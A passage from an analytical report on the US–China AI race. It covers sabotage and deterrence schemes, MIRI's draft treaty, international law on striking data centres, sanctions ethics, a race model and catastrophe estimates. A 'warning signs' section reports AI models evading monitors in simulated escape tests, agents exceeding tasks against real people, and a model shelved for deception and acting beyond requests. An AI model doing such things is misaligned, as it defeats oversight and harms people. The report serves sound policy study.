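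Delaney describes this 25% as the chance that such threats and attacks will slow AI by at least six months. But his second estimate already includes a six-month delay, so by his figures the chance of that delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. That leaves about 17% for the most dangerous outcome, in which China's attacks succeed and the United States refuses to give way. The United States might then rebuild somewhere safer instead of retaliating, so 17% is not an estimate of the chance of war.

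Delaney calls his premises "largely independent". They don't have to be if each estimate assumes that the earlier premises are true. But independence matters if the two 60% figures are only general impressions of how bold China is and how cautious the United States is. He notes that China is more likely to attack if it expects the United States to back down.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that American leaders are cautious and a 40% chance that they are resolute, and China can tell which they are. These and the other figures in this table are invented, but both averages are still 60%.

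| American leaders | China attacks | United States would back down | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (60% chance) | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Resolute (40% chance) | 30% | 15% | 4.5% |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 45% |

If the premises were independent, both would hold 36% of the time. Here both hold 45% of the time, because China mostly attacks when the United States is likely to give way. Multiplying 45% by 0.7 gives about 32%, compared with Delaney's 25%, and the probability of the most dangerous outcome falls from 17% to about 11%.

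The estimate could also be lower. The more decisive superintelligence looks, the more China will want to stop the United States, and the less willing the United States will be to give it up. If this cut the chance of backing down to 40%, the two results would swap, with a 17% chance that the United States backs down and a 25% chance that it doesn't. Without any knowledge of how the premises are connected, the three figures are compatible with any estimate from 0% to 60%.

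The sum also leaves out the best outcome for MAIM, in which the United States believes the threat and never races, so China has nothing to attack. Delaney mentions this possibility but doesn't give it a number. His figures are one careful person's judgement, and they are most useful for showing that the result depends heavily on how the United States would respond to an attack.

### Should AI projects be easy to sabotage?

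If MAIM is right, strong computer security can be dangerous. A government that can see into a rival's project is less likely to panic, and one that can disable the project with a cyber operation does not need missiles. Delaney therefore suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, which is meant to keep out the most capable governments. Delaney suggests they should also want remote data centres, away from important military and civilian sites.

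Hendrycks and colleagues compare their idea to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. Both sides chose to stay vulnerable because a country with good defences might be tempted to strike first.

The comparison is imperfect because an undefended AI model, unlike an undefended city, can be copied. A trained model is a set of files, and an intruder who can damage the files may well be able to copy them. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. In a comment below their article, a defender of MAIM replied that theft could be a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries.

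The ability to steal each other's AI models may make two great powers less likely to fight. If China can always copy the best American model, it has less reason to fear American dominance and less reason to attack, although it has fewer chips on which to run the copy. But the theft also puts a dangerous system in the hands of another government, whose engineers may know less about controlling it. Criminals and terrorists could exploit the same security weaknesses, and Hendrycks and his co-authors also want to keep powerful AI away from terrorists. Security would have to be weak enough for Chinese intelligence to get through but strong enough to stop everybody else, and the gap between their hacking abilities will probably narrow as AI makes hacking easier.

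Inspection is a better solution in principle, because a government can let in inspectors without leaving its models open to theft. But it requires far more trust, and the inspectors might be spies.

### Protection and reassurance

In 2026 several researchers proposed nearly the opposite of MAIM. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse and protect their data centres so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry. They focus on avoiding disaster during the race rather than on winning or slowing it.

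Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly. A country behind in one field might then be ahead in another, and no country would suddenly have to choose between war and subjection. Protecting data centres makes sense under those conditions. But if recursive self-improvement gave one side a sudden lead, well-protected data centres would make that lead harder to stop, and the weaker side might attack before the protection was complete. Mazarr accepts that leaders who expected a sudden shift could act dangerously, even if they were wrong.

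Patell and Guest look at how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. It could make public commitments, restrict how officials use AI, or instruct its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. Such promises are hard to believe, because a country with overwhelming power would face few consequences for breaking them, and its next leaders might want different things.

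Even partial reassurance could help, though. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that AI can give one country lasting dominance, a 50% chance that the United States will get there, and a 60% chance that it would then destroy the rival's government. Multiplying these gives a 15% chance of disaster. If the rival would risk war at anything above 10%, a US promise that lowers the last figure to 30% cuts the total to 7.5% and may keep the peace. The rival doesn't have to fully believe the promise as long as it already doubts that lasting dominance is possible or that the United States will achieve it.

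Reassurance also makes threats more effective, because complying then looks safer. Neither reassurance nor protection does much to reduce the danger that a country will lose control of its own AI, and that danger is the main reason for MIRI's treaty.

### Would an outsider accept Article XII?

A country outside MIRI's treaty would have no obvious reason to accept an attack on its data centres under the treaty. *Article XII* allows members to attack non-members, but only members promise not to retaliate.

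MIRI hopes to avoid the problem by making the outsiders few and weak. It expects the United States and China to join early, along with countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands that control essential parts of chip production. Members could offer other countries technical help and access to computing power for approved purposes. Countries that stayed out could not buy advanced chips, and members could ban imports of their AI services. The outsiders' existing chips would wear out, so their capacity to train large models should shrink over time.

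This is the strongest part of the plan. Advanced AI chips are extremely hard to make without the few companies that now dominate the process, and a country without such chips could not train a leading model in a reasonable time. MIRI acknowledges that better algorithms could slowly reduce the number of chips needed.

MIRI cites North Korea and Iran to show how the world can deal with countries that pursue forbidden technology, but these examples are less encouraging. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. Iran's enemies repeatedly sabotaged its programme and eventually went to war with it. These cases may have discouraged other countries from trying, but they also suggest that a determined outsider will endure great hardship, and that sanctions and sabotage may be followed by war.

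Putting sanctions first may also make little difference when it matters most. Sanctions that worked have taken years on average, while a recursion might take months. The draft lets members skip sanctions in emergencies, and a government that believes a rival is about to build superintelligence will surely call that an emergency.

Even a member might not keep its promise when foreign missiles hit its own data centres. The promise covers only attacks that meet the treaty's conditions, such as being necessary and proportionate. A government that denies wrongdoing can therefore claim that the attack broke the treaty and that it is free to respond. The Executive Council would eventually review the attack, but the victim would have to decide what to do long before then.

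A country that left would have a year to help put its large chip clusters out of use, and members could still attack it afterwards if it raced for superintelligence. These terms make it harder to leave suddenly, but they also give a government that distrusts the other members a good reason never to join.

The treaty would therefore work best against small countries that depend on others for chips. If the United States, China or Russia did not join, a Protective Action against that country would mean attacking a nuclear power that had never agreed to the rules.

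## What do law and ethics forbid?

A government that bombed a rival's data centre in peacetime to stop the rival from building superintelligence would almost certainly violate the UN Charter. The legality of covert sabotage is harder to judge, and economic sanctions are largely legal even when they kill people.

One body of law governs whether a state may use force, and another governs how its forces may fight during a war. Obeying one doesn't excuse breaking the other, so a country that is lawfully defending itself can still commit war crimes.

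In the earlier example, two imaginary countries, Northland and Southland, misread each other's moves over an island. Now Northland wants to stop a company from training an advanced AI model in a data centre near Southland's capital. A hospital keeps its patients' records in the same building, which gets its electricity from the city's power plant.

### Sabotage in peacetime

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. Governments generally decide whether a cyber operation counts as force by comparing its scale and effects with those of a conventional attack. *Use of force*, published by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, quotes Australia's version of this test. In 2012 Harold Koh, the US State Department's legal adviser, said that an operation causing "death, injury, or significant destruction" would probably count as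 force. His examples, which appear in the Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2023), include causing a nuclear meltdown and making aircraft crash.

The Tallinn centre also brought together the experts who wrote the best-known guide to this law, the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013). A second edition in 2017 added peacetime operations. The manual is influential but is not legally binding, because it gives only their views, as Jensen explains in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2018).

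An armed attack is the gravest kind of force and, in most governments' view, the only kind that gives the victim a right to fight back. Northland's options would probably fall out like this:

| What Northland does | Likely status in peacetime |
|---|---|
| Copies the model | Not force, though some governments consider it unlawful |
| Secretly makes the model worse | Probably not force, but possibly unlawful interference |
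| Ruins the chips beyond repair | Probably force |
| Cuts the city's power for an hour, harming nobody | Disputed, but very unlikely to be an armed attack |
| Cuts the city's power, and patients die | Force, and perhaps an armed attack |
| Hits the building with a missile | Force, and almost certainly an armed attack |

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen think that most cyber sabotage of a rival's AI work would not amount to a use of force. They note in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* that many lawyers believe Stuxnet was a use of force, but that no government has said so.

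Sabotage short of force can still break the rule against intervention, which forbids one state to coerce another over matters the other has the right to decide. Corn and Jensen argue that the intended outcome is decisive, so an operation meant to dictate a rival's choices is more likely to be unlawful. This is a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Quietly spoiling a model may not coerce anyone, but threatening Southland with more sabotage unless it stops looks a lot like coercion.

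Governments also disagree about whether an intrusion that does no damage violates a country's sovereignty. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes the main positions. France and the African Union regard any unauthorised access as a violation. Japan and most Western governments require physical damage, loss of function or interference with the work of government. Britain doesn't accept that a separate rule on sovereignty exists yet, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position. Kurosaki points out that the British and American positions leave both countries free to spy but without a clear legal complaint if someone steals their AI models.

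The ban on threats also limits deterrence. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that if a use of force would be unlawful, declaring a readiness to use it is unlawful too. A government therefore may not threaten to bomb a data centre if bombing it would be unlawful.

### Countermeasures and self-defence

If Southland breaks the law first, Northland may take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts meant to make the other state stop or pay compensation. Austria's 2024 statement, quoted by CCDCOE, gives the usual limits. Countermeasures may not involve force and must be proportionate. The injured state must first demand that the other stop and give notice of what it plans to do, except in urgent cases. For example, Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube after Hungary failed to meet its obligations in a joint dam project. According to Chatham House, the International Court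 of Justice ruled the diversion unlawful because it was disproportionate.

Northland can't use countermeasures at present, because no general rule forbids Southland from training an AI model. If Southland had joined MIRI's agreement and then broken it, other members could respond with countermeasures, possibly including sabotage short of force. Allowing countermeasures may be the most useful legal effect of such a treaty, and it doesn't depend on Article XII.

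Firing missiles requires a much stronger justification. Without Southland's consent or the Security Council's authorisation, Northland would have to claim self-defence, which Article 51 of the Charter preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Graham (2024), *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law*, is the most detailed recent account of the rules. Force must be necessary, so a country has to use any reasonable alternative first, and proportionate, meaning limited to what will stop the attack. The response needn't take the same form as the attack, so a country may answer a missile with a cyber operation or the reverse.

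### Could superintelligence be an imminent attack?

Article XII of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter and asserts that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" against superintelligence. This claim is much weaker than the draft suggests, and MIRI admits in the draft to being "not well-versed in international law".

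A country may use force in self-defence once an enemy has launched a missile, even before it lands. Many governments also accept the use of force against an attack that is imminent but hasn't begun, although Germany doesn't. Graham finds no agreement on what "imminent" means. But even governments with a broad view of self-defence accept that some threats are too remote to justify force, which makes preventive war illegal.

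Bethlehem (2012) gives the most permissive list in wide use of considerations for deciding whether a state may use force to stop an expected attack. Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, was writing about attacks by terrorist groups. Officials in Australia, Britain and the United States have endorsed the list. The considerations are how soon and how likely the attack is, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern of armed activity, how much damage it would do, and whether there will be another chance to stop it with less harm to bystanders.

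MIRI has a serious argument on two of these points. If superintelligence would kill everyone, no attack could do more damage, and once it exists there may be no second chance to stop it. The timing and probability are much harder to establish, and Southland has no pattern of armed activity. The larger problem is that Article 51 is about attacks, and Southland isn't planning one. If its company lost control of the model, the result might be worse than any war, but it would be an accident.

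Northland's case would be stronger if it had good evidence that Southland meant to use the finished model to disable Northland's nuclear forces, and that the last chance to prevent this was during the training run. Corn and Jensen consider China's AI development "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack, but they were discussing research in general, not a project on the verge of superintelligence.

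Atomic weapons offer a partial precedent. In 1946 a group of American advisers that included Robert Oppenheimer argued that an "armed attack" should now include some of the steps before dropping a bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission told the Security Council that a violation of atomic controls might be grave enough to justify self-defence. But the proposed controls never came into force. An atomic bomb is also plainly a weapon, whereas the same AI model could be used to plan a war or to read X-rays.

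The plea of necessity might fit an accident better. A government making this plea argues that breaking a rule was the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. Kurosaki calls it narrow and contested. It might excuse Northland for wiping the model, but on the usual view it can't excuse an unlawful use of force such as a missile strike.

The Security Council could authorise force if it decided that a project threatened international peace. However, the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such a decision, which rules out Council-authorised action against the countries most likely to build superintelligence.

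Article XII might make some attacks on members lawful, because force used with a country's consent doesn't violate the Charter, and joining the treaty would be a kind of advance consent. But it is doubtful that this consent would still count if the member objected at the time of the attack. Countries outside the treaty would not have consented, and the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

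MIRI's later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lists Stuxnet and the June 2025 strikes on Iran among its precedents. These show that governments carry out such attacks, but they don't establish a right to do so.

### The same data centre in wartime

If Northland and Southland are already at war, the rule of distinction permits an attack on the data centre only if it is a military objective. To be one, the centre must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must bring a definite military advantage. Otherwise an attack is unlawful however few civilians it would hurt, as an article on Just Security about civilian infrastructure emphasises.

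The most important fact is therefore what Southland's army does with the model. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a data centre can be a lawful target if the army uses it now or almost certainly will. It isn't enough that a military model was trained there last year, or that a company is training a school chatbot there that the army might one day find useful. When in doubt, attackers must presume that a building is civilian. They may not attack it to find out whether the army uses it, which was the purpose Iranian media gave for the Gulf strikes.

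Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) concluded that Iran's strikes on the AWS sites were probably war crimes. Just Security was more cautious, because outsiders don't know whether any army was using the sites. But RUSI thinks Iran very probably didn't know either, and the presumption of civilian status applies when there is such doubt, so on the public evidence the strikes in the UAE look unlawful.

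If Southland's army does use the model, the whole building may become a military objective, on what a lawyer quoted by The Intercept (2026) called the dominant view. The United States and Israel wouldn't count damage to the hospital's servers, because they don't count damage to the civilian parts of an indivisible target. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count it, and expects attackers to try to spare such parts. On either view, if patients would foreseeably die because doctors couldn't see their records, Northland must count those deaths. It doesn't have to count mere inconvenience, such as a banking app that stops working.

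Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for weighing patients against an AI model, but some facts clearly matter. Destroying the model gains Northland little if Southland has a copy elsewhere, and fewer patients are at risk if the hospital has backups. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, argues that backups shouldn't affect whether a site offers a military advantage at all. Just Security agrees that a backed-up site can still be a target, but would count the smaller advantage when weighing it against civilian harm. That seems right, because otherwise an army could justify killing patients to destroy something its enemy could quickly restore.

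Northland must also take all feasible precautions. On the Red Cross's view, if it can disable the army's model without affecting the hospital's servers, it has to do that instead of bombing the building. Attacking the power plant needs a separate justification. The plant might be a military objective because it supplies a military data centre, but a blackout would endanger the whole city, including people on ventilators at home. If Northland could get the same result by attacking the data centre, it should do that instead.

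These targeting rules apply only to operations that count as attacks, and it is unclear which cyber operations do. The Tallinn experts defined an attack as an operation expected to injure people or damage objects. Most also included loss of function if restoring it would require new physical parts. The Red Cross took a broader view in a 2019 position paper. It said that disabling a computer is an attack even without physical damage, and that the special protection of hospitals covers their data. Not all governments have accepted this view, but it makes more sense than the narrower one because deleting a patient's allergy record can be as deadly as destroying the computer that holds it.

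Southland also has a duty to take feasible steps to protect its own civilians from the effects of attacks, for instance by keeping military computing separate from medical records. South Korea built a separate data centre for defence documents and plans. Under Article V of MIRI's draft, members should similarly avoid keeping AI chips with unrelated computers, which would probably protect patients more than anything in Article XII.

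### "Wherever practical, subject to mission requirements"

Article XII's limit on civilian harm is weaker than existing law, mainly because it is "subject to mission requirements", which suggests that the mission comes first. Existing law lets commanders consider whether an operation will succeed, but only as one consideration, and they must cancel an attack that would do excessive harm to civilians even if the mission then fails. The article's phrase "wherever practical" is close to "feasible", the term used in existing law.

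The difference would matter if only an attack on the power plant could stop the training. Existing law might then forbid the attack, but Northland could argue under Article XII that the mission required a blackout.

The article says Protective Actions must be "necessary and proportionate", but it means proportionate to preventing dangerous AI development, so the more dangerous a government believes the AI to be, the more harm the government may do. The draft is better than existing law in one respect, because it expressly protects "essential services", while lawyers still disagree about whether losing a service counts as harm if nothing is physically damaged. Members would remain bound by the laws of war whatever the treaty said, but it would be easy to replace the phrase with the existing duty and add a ban on excessive harm.

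### The warrants over Ukraine's power grid

Commanders can face personal charges for attacks on infrastructure. In March 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Lieutenant General Sergei Kobylash and Admiral Viktor Sokolov over Russia's strikes on Ukrainian power plants and substations between October 2022 and March 2023. DW reported that in June 2024 the court also sought the arrest of the former defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, over the same campaign.

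In *Statement by Prosecutor Karim A.A. Khan KC*, Khan (2024) argued against the first two that the targets were civilian and that, where some may have been military objectives, the expected harm to civilians was "clearly excessive". An attack that causes excessive harm breaks the ordinary rule, but it is a crime under the court's statute only if the harm is clearly excessive. The judges also found reasonable grounds to believe that the campaign was a crime against humanity, because the strikes were part of a repeated pattern under a state policy. A government that blacked out one city after another to stop AI projects could face a similar charge.

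Russia is not a member of the International Criminal Court and says Ukraine's power grid is a legitimate military target, according to Arab News' *International Criminal Court issues arrest warrants for Russia's Shoigu and Gerasimov*. Arrest warrants require much less evidence than convictions. The warrants for Shoigu and Gerasimov are good evidence that attacking a power grid can be a crime, but no judgment has yet settled when it is.

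Enforcement also depends on someone recording the harm. American strikes during the Caracas raid reportedly killed as many as four civilians and destroyed a warehouse of supplies for dialysis patients. The US command responsible had no system for receiving reports of civilian harm, according to Airwars' *U.S. Military Command That Attacked Venezuela Gutted Its Civilian Harm Team* (2026).

### Why may governments do by sanctions what they may not do by siege?

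In war, an army may not starve civilians as a method of fighting. A navy may not impose a blockade that would do excessive harm to civilians, and it must let relief through if they run short of food. These rules apply only in armed conflict. If Northland's warships stop a cargo of chlorine bound for Southland's waterworks during a war, its officers may have to answer for the cholera that follows. Hardly any binding rule applies when Northland's treasury blocks the same cargo by scaring every bank out of handling the payment.

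The main reason is that states have no general duty to trade with each other. Refusing to trade is usually retorsion, which Australia, as quoted by CCDCOE, defines as an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua didn't violate the customary rule against intervention, although it broke a treaty between the two countries. Human rights treaties mainly protect people in a government's own territory or under its control. In 1997 a UN committee said that sanctions must take account of rights such as food and health, but the committee has no power to enforce this.

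Some sanctions are easier to challenge, but on grounds that have little to do with civilian deaths. Freezing a foreign central bank's reserves may be lawful only as a countermeasure, and many governments object when the United States penalises foreign companies for trading with a third country.

### Are civilians being used as a means?

The philosopher Joy Gordon argued in *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy* (1999) that broad sanctions are morally much like a siege. They fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and in practice they hurt children, the old and the sick most. They also use people as a means, because a plan for hungry citizens to put pressure on their rulers depends on those citizens' hunger. Gordon thought sanctions failed on utilitarian grounds as well, because they do great harm and seldom achieve their political aims.

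In his reply, *More Ethical than Not*, the political scientist George Lopez objected to treating all sanctions as sieges. Governments can design them as "surgical tools", aimed at leaders and what they need. Defenders of sanctions add that rulers who keep the remaining food and medicine for their supporters bear much of the blame.

Gordon has the better argument about embargoes on whole economies, and Lopez has the better one about asset freezes and arms embargoes. A ruler's guilt doesn't excuse a sanctioning government that could foresee what the ruler would do. Lopez's distinction is also less clear in practice, because a narrow financial sanction can cause a shortage of insulin when banks and suppliers refuse even legal trade.

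The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, helps to separate these cases. It permits an act with a foreseen harmful side effect if the act isn't wrong in itself, the harm is neither the aim nor the means to it, and the good achieved is important enough to justify the harm. A useful test of the second condition is whether the plan would still work if no civilian suffered. Chip controls pass, because they work by keeping chips from developers. Mike Pompeo's hope that hardship would make Iranians rise up fails, because it relied on the hardship. The doctrine could permit bombing Southland's data centre if few patients were likely to die, but not blacking out the city to make its residents demand an end to the project.

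Critics reply that intentions make no difference to the people killed, and that governments can describe almost any harm as a side effect. Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, therefore added a requirement that attackers reduce the harm even at some disadvantage to themselves. For sanctions, that could mean not fining banks for honest mistakes, even if some money got past the sanctions.

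Just war theorists also hold that war must be a last resort, which governments often take to mean that sanctions should come first. The ethicist Albert Pierce questioned this in 1996, arguing that sanctions can do enough harm to need the same moral scrutiny as force, and that a small military operation may sometimes be better. He had a point, since an embargo that kills thousands of children isn't a milder step than destroying an empty building. But a strike on a nuclear-armed state's data centre could start a far deadlier war, so trying sanctions first still makes sense against the most likely AI rivals.

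### Can extreme stakes override the rules?

MIRI's annotated draft compares the danger from one superintelligence outside the treaty to that of "a mass thermonuclear exchange". MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". If everyone's life is at risk, it can seem absurd to let a legal definition of "imminent" prevent a strike.

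In the best-known argument of this kind, Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that a country in a "supreme emergency" may break even the ban on attacking civilians, provided that the danger is both close and horrifying. His example was Britain's bombing of German cities when it was fighting almost alone and had few other ways to hurt Nazi Germany. But the raids went on long after the emergency had passed, and most of the Germans they killed died in those later years. Walzer thought the later raids were wrong.

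The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected that Walzer had no good reason to reserve the exemption for states, and that if everyone who feels desperate may claim it, the ban on killing civilians means very little. In an AI race, both sides could claim it. Northland might say that Southland's model threatens humanity, while Southland might say that only its model can save it from Northland. The evidence of danger is also weaker than Britain's was in the summer of 1940, when Germany had already conquered most of Western Europe. Experts still disagree about whether superintelligence would kill anyone. People may demand less evidence before acting when the predicted disaster is worse, and almost anything could then become permissible.

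Someone who accepts MIRI's prediction can defend a strike on a remote data centre that would kill few people without claiming a moral exemption, because the doctrine of double effect already allows more incidental harm when there is a greater disaster to prevent. They would need an exemption only to defend deliberately hurting civilians, for instance by starving a country or blacking out its cities until the government gives in. Governments determined to keep a major project have rarely given it up under that kind of pressure, so the argument from extreme stakes is weakest for the measures that need the exemption.

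## What would an unregulated AI race cost?

An unregulated AI race could end in a catastrophe deadlier than any war, but expert estimates of the chance range from well under 1% to near certainty. Researchers can study past sanctions and missile strikes through statistics and damaged buildings, but for the AI race they have to rely on theory, early warning signs and their own judgement.

### What counts as unregulated?

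In an unregulated AI race, countries and companies compete to build the most powerful AI without binding international limits on speed or safety, though domestic rules may apply. No such international limits exist today, but people disagree about how hard governments are racing.

Domestic rules exist, especially in the United States. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers with over $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical incident. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

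A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The American government can therefore stop a release, but none of these rules limits how powerful a model a company may train, and a Chinese laboratory that doesn't sell to Americans can ignore them.

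### Why competition lowers safety

Competition can push teams into risks that none of them wants. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, show this with a simple model. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins the race, and its score is

**capability − safety**

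The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. If both take full precautions, each has a 50% chance of winning safely. But each can improve its own chance by taking slightly fewer precautions.

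| Safety level of both teams | Each team's chance of winning safely | A team's chance if it alone cuts safety by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 54% |
| 0.75 | 37.5% | 38.7% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 23.8% |

Once both teams have cut safety to 0.5, neither gains by cutting it further. At that point the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster, and each team's chance of success is half what it was when both were careful.

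With n teams, each chooses a safety level of µ/(e × n) or 1, whichever is lower. More teams make the race more dangerous because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so each has less reason to be careful.

Knowing more about rivals can also make the race more dangerous. Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability is 0.8 and the runner-up's is 0.6. If e is 1, losing is worth nothing to the runner-up, so it will take almost any risk to get ahead. The leader can be sure of winning only if it cuts its safety to 0.2, because the runner-up could then do no better than tie, even with no precautions. A smaller gap between them would make the race more dangerous because the leader would have to cut its safety further.

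The formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, capability matters more (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

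Lower enmity between teams makes the race safer in every case, as does a technology for which skill matters more and cutting corners helps less. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, more teams can make the race safer, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that had no need to take risks.

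These results point to a risk in plans that rely on spying, since better intelligence about a rival's progress could make both sides less careful. The model doesn't cover information about a rival's precautions, but two teams that could check each other's precautions might agree to keep them.

Nobody knows the real values of µ and e, so the percentages are only illustrations. An enmity of 1 is extreme, because few governments would be indifferent between a rival's success and a catastrophe that might kill their own people. In the model, precautions always slow a team down, but some safety work also improves the product, because customers want AI that does what they ask.

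The gap between real competitors seems to be narrowing, at least in hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute compared leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. It found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

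### What could go wrong?

The largest potential loss is control of the AI. An AI with goals its developers didn't intend might seek power or resources, since these are useful for almost any goal, and a sufficiently capable one might succeed. Barnett and Scher think this will happen by default if companies build superintelligence soon, and that it would probably lead to human extinction.

People could also misuse AI that works as intended, for instance to develop biological weapons. A race makes this more likely if companies release powerful models before anyone has worked out how to prevent such uses, and developers can't take back an open-weight model once it is public.

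Even without an attack, AI could concentrate power in very few hands. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. AI that did their work would remove that obstacle, and a government or company with a large lead in AI might use it to dominate other countries or stay in power indefinitely.

A race could also lead to preventive war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence) that AI might make nuclear deterrence less stable. AI that could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers would make a first strike more tempting. A country that believed, even mistakenly, that a rival had this ability might keep its missiles ready to fire at short notice.

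They also describe two slower dangers. Rapid change could damage one institution after another until society can no longer cope, or people could gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose control even if no AI system disobeys.

If each of these five dangers (AI takeover, misuse that includes seizing power, preventive war and the two slower ones) independently had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. But the dangers may not be independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that making one less likely could make another more likely. For example, AI that reliably obeys its owner is less likely to take over but more useful to a dictator.

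The form of the race matters too. Barnett and Scher compare two kinds of race with two alternatives:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies compete under light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| The US government runs a national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
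| Countries agree to halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Lock-in here means a lasting harmful order, such as a global dictatorship. The ratings are only the judgement of two researchers who favour a halt, but the trade-off between the first two rows is plausible. A government could keep its best models from terrorists more easily than several competing companies could, but other governments would have more reason to fear it.

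### Warning signs in 2026

AI systems are becoming harder to monitor, according to AISI. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked how easily monitors could catch misbehaviour in the models AISI tests before release. It found that many of the properties monitors depend on were weakening, some faster than expected.

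AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they are better at controlling what that reasoning reveals when asked to. When researchers told recent models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, the models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

These tests measured what models can do on request, not whether they would do it unprompted. An incident that AISI reported in August is more worrying. During a test of hacking ability, AI agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), this happened in a small number of runs and was one of several such incidents across the industry. AISI paused its riskiest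 tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work.

In September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what users had asked without checking with them, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

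The decision is evidence of both the danger and restraint. OpenAI had built a model it considered too deceptive to sell, and it cancelled the launch despite competition. It gave up fairly little, though, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company might behave differently if waiting meant losing its lead for good. A company can also still use a cancelled model internally, and the model could help build the next one.

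### How likely is a catastrophe?

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asking how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but respondents disagreed enormously. The mean was about 16% because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

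| Who | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (2022) | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI specialists (2022) | The same | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers (2023) | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power | 5% (median) |
| Geoffrey Hinton (2024) | AI wipes out humanity within 30 years | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei (2025) | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |

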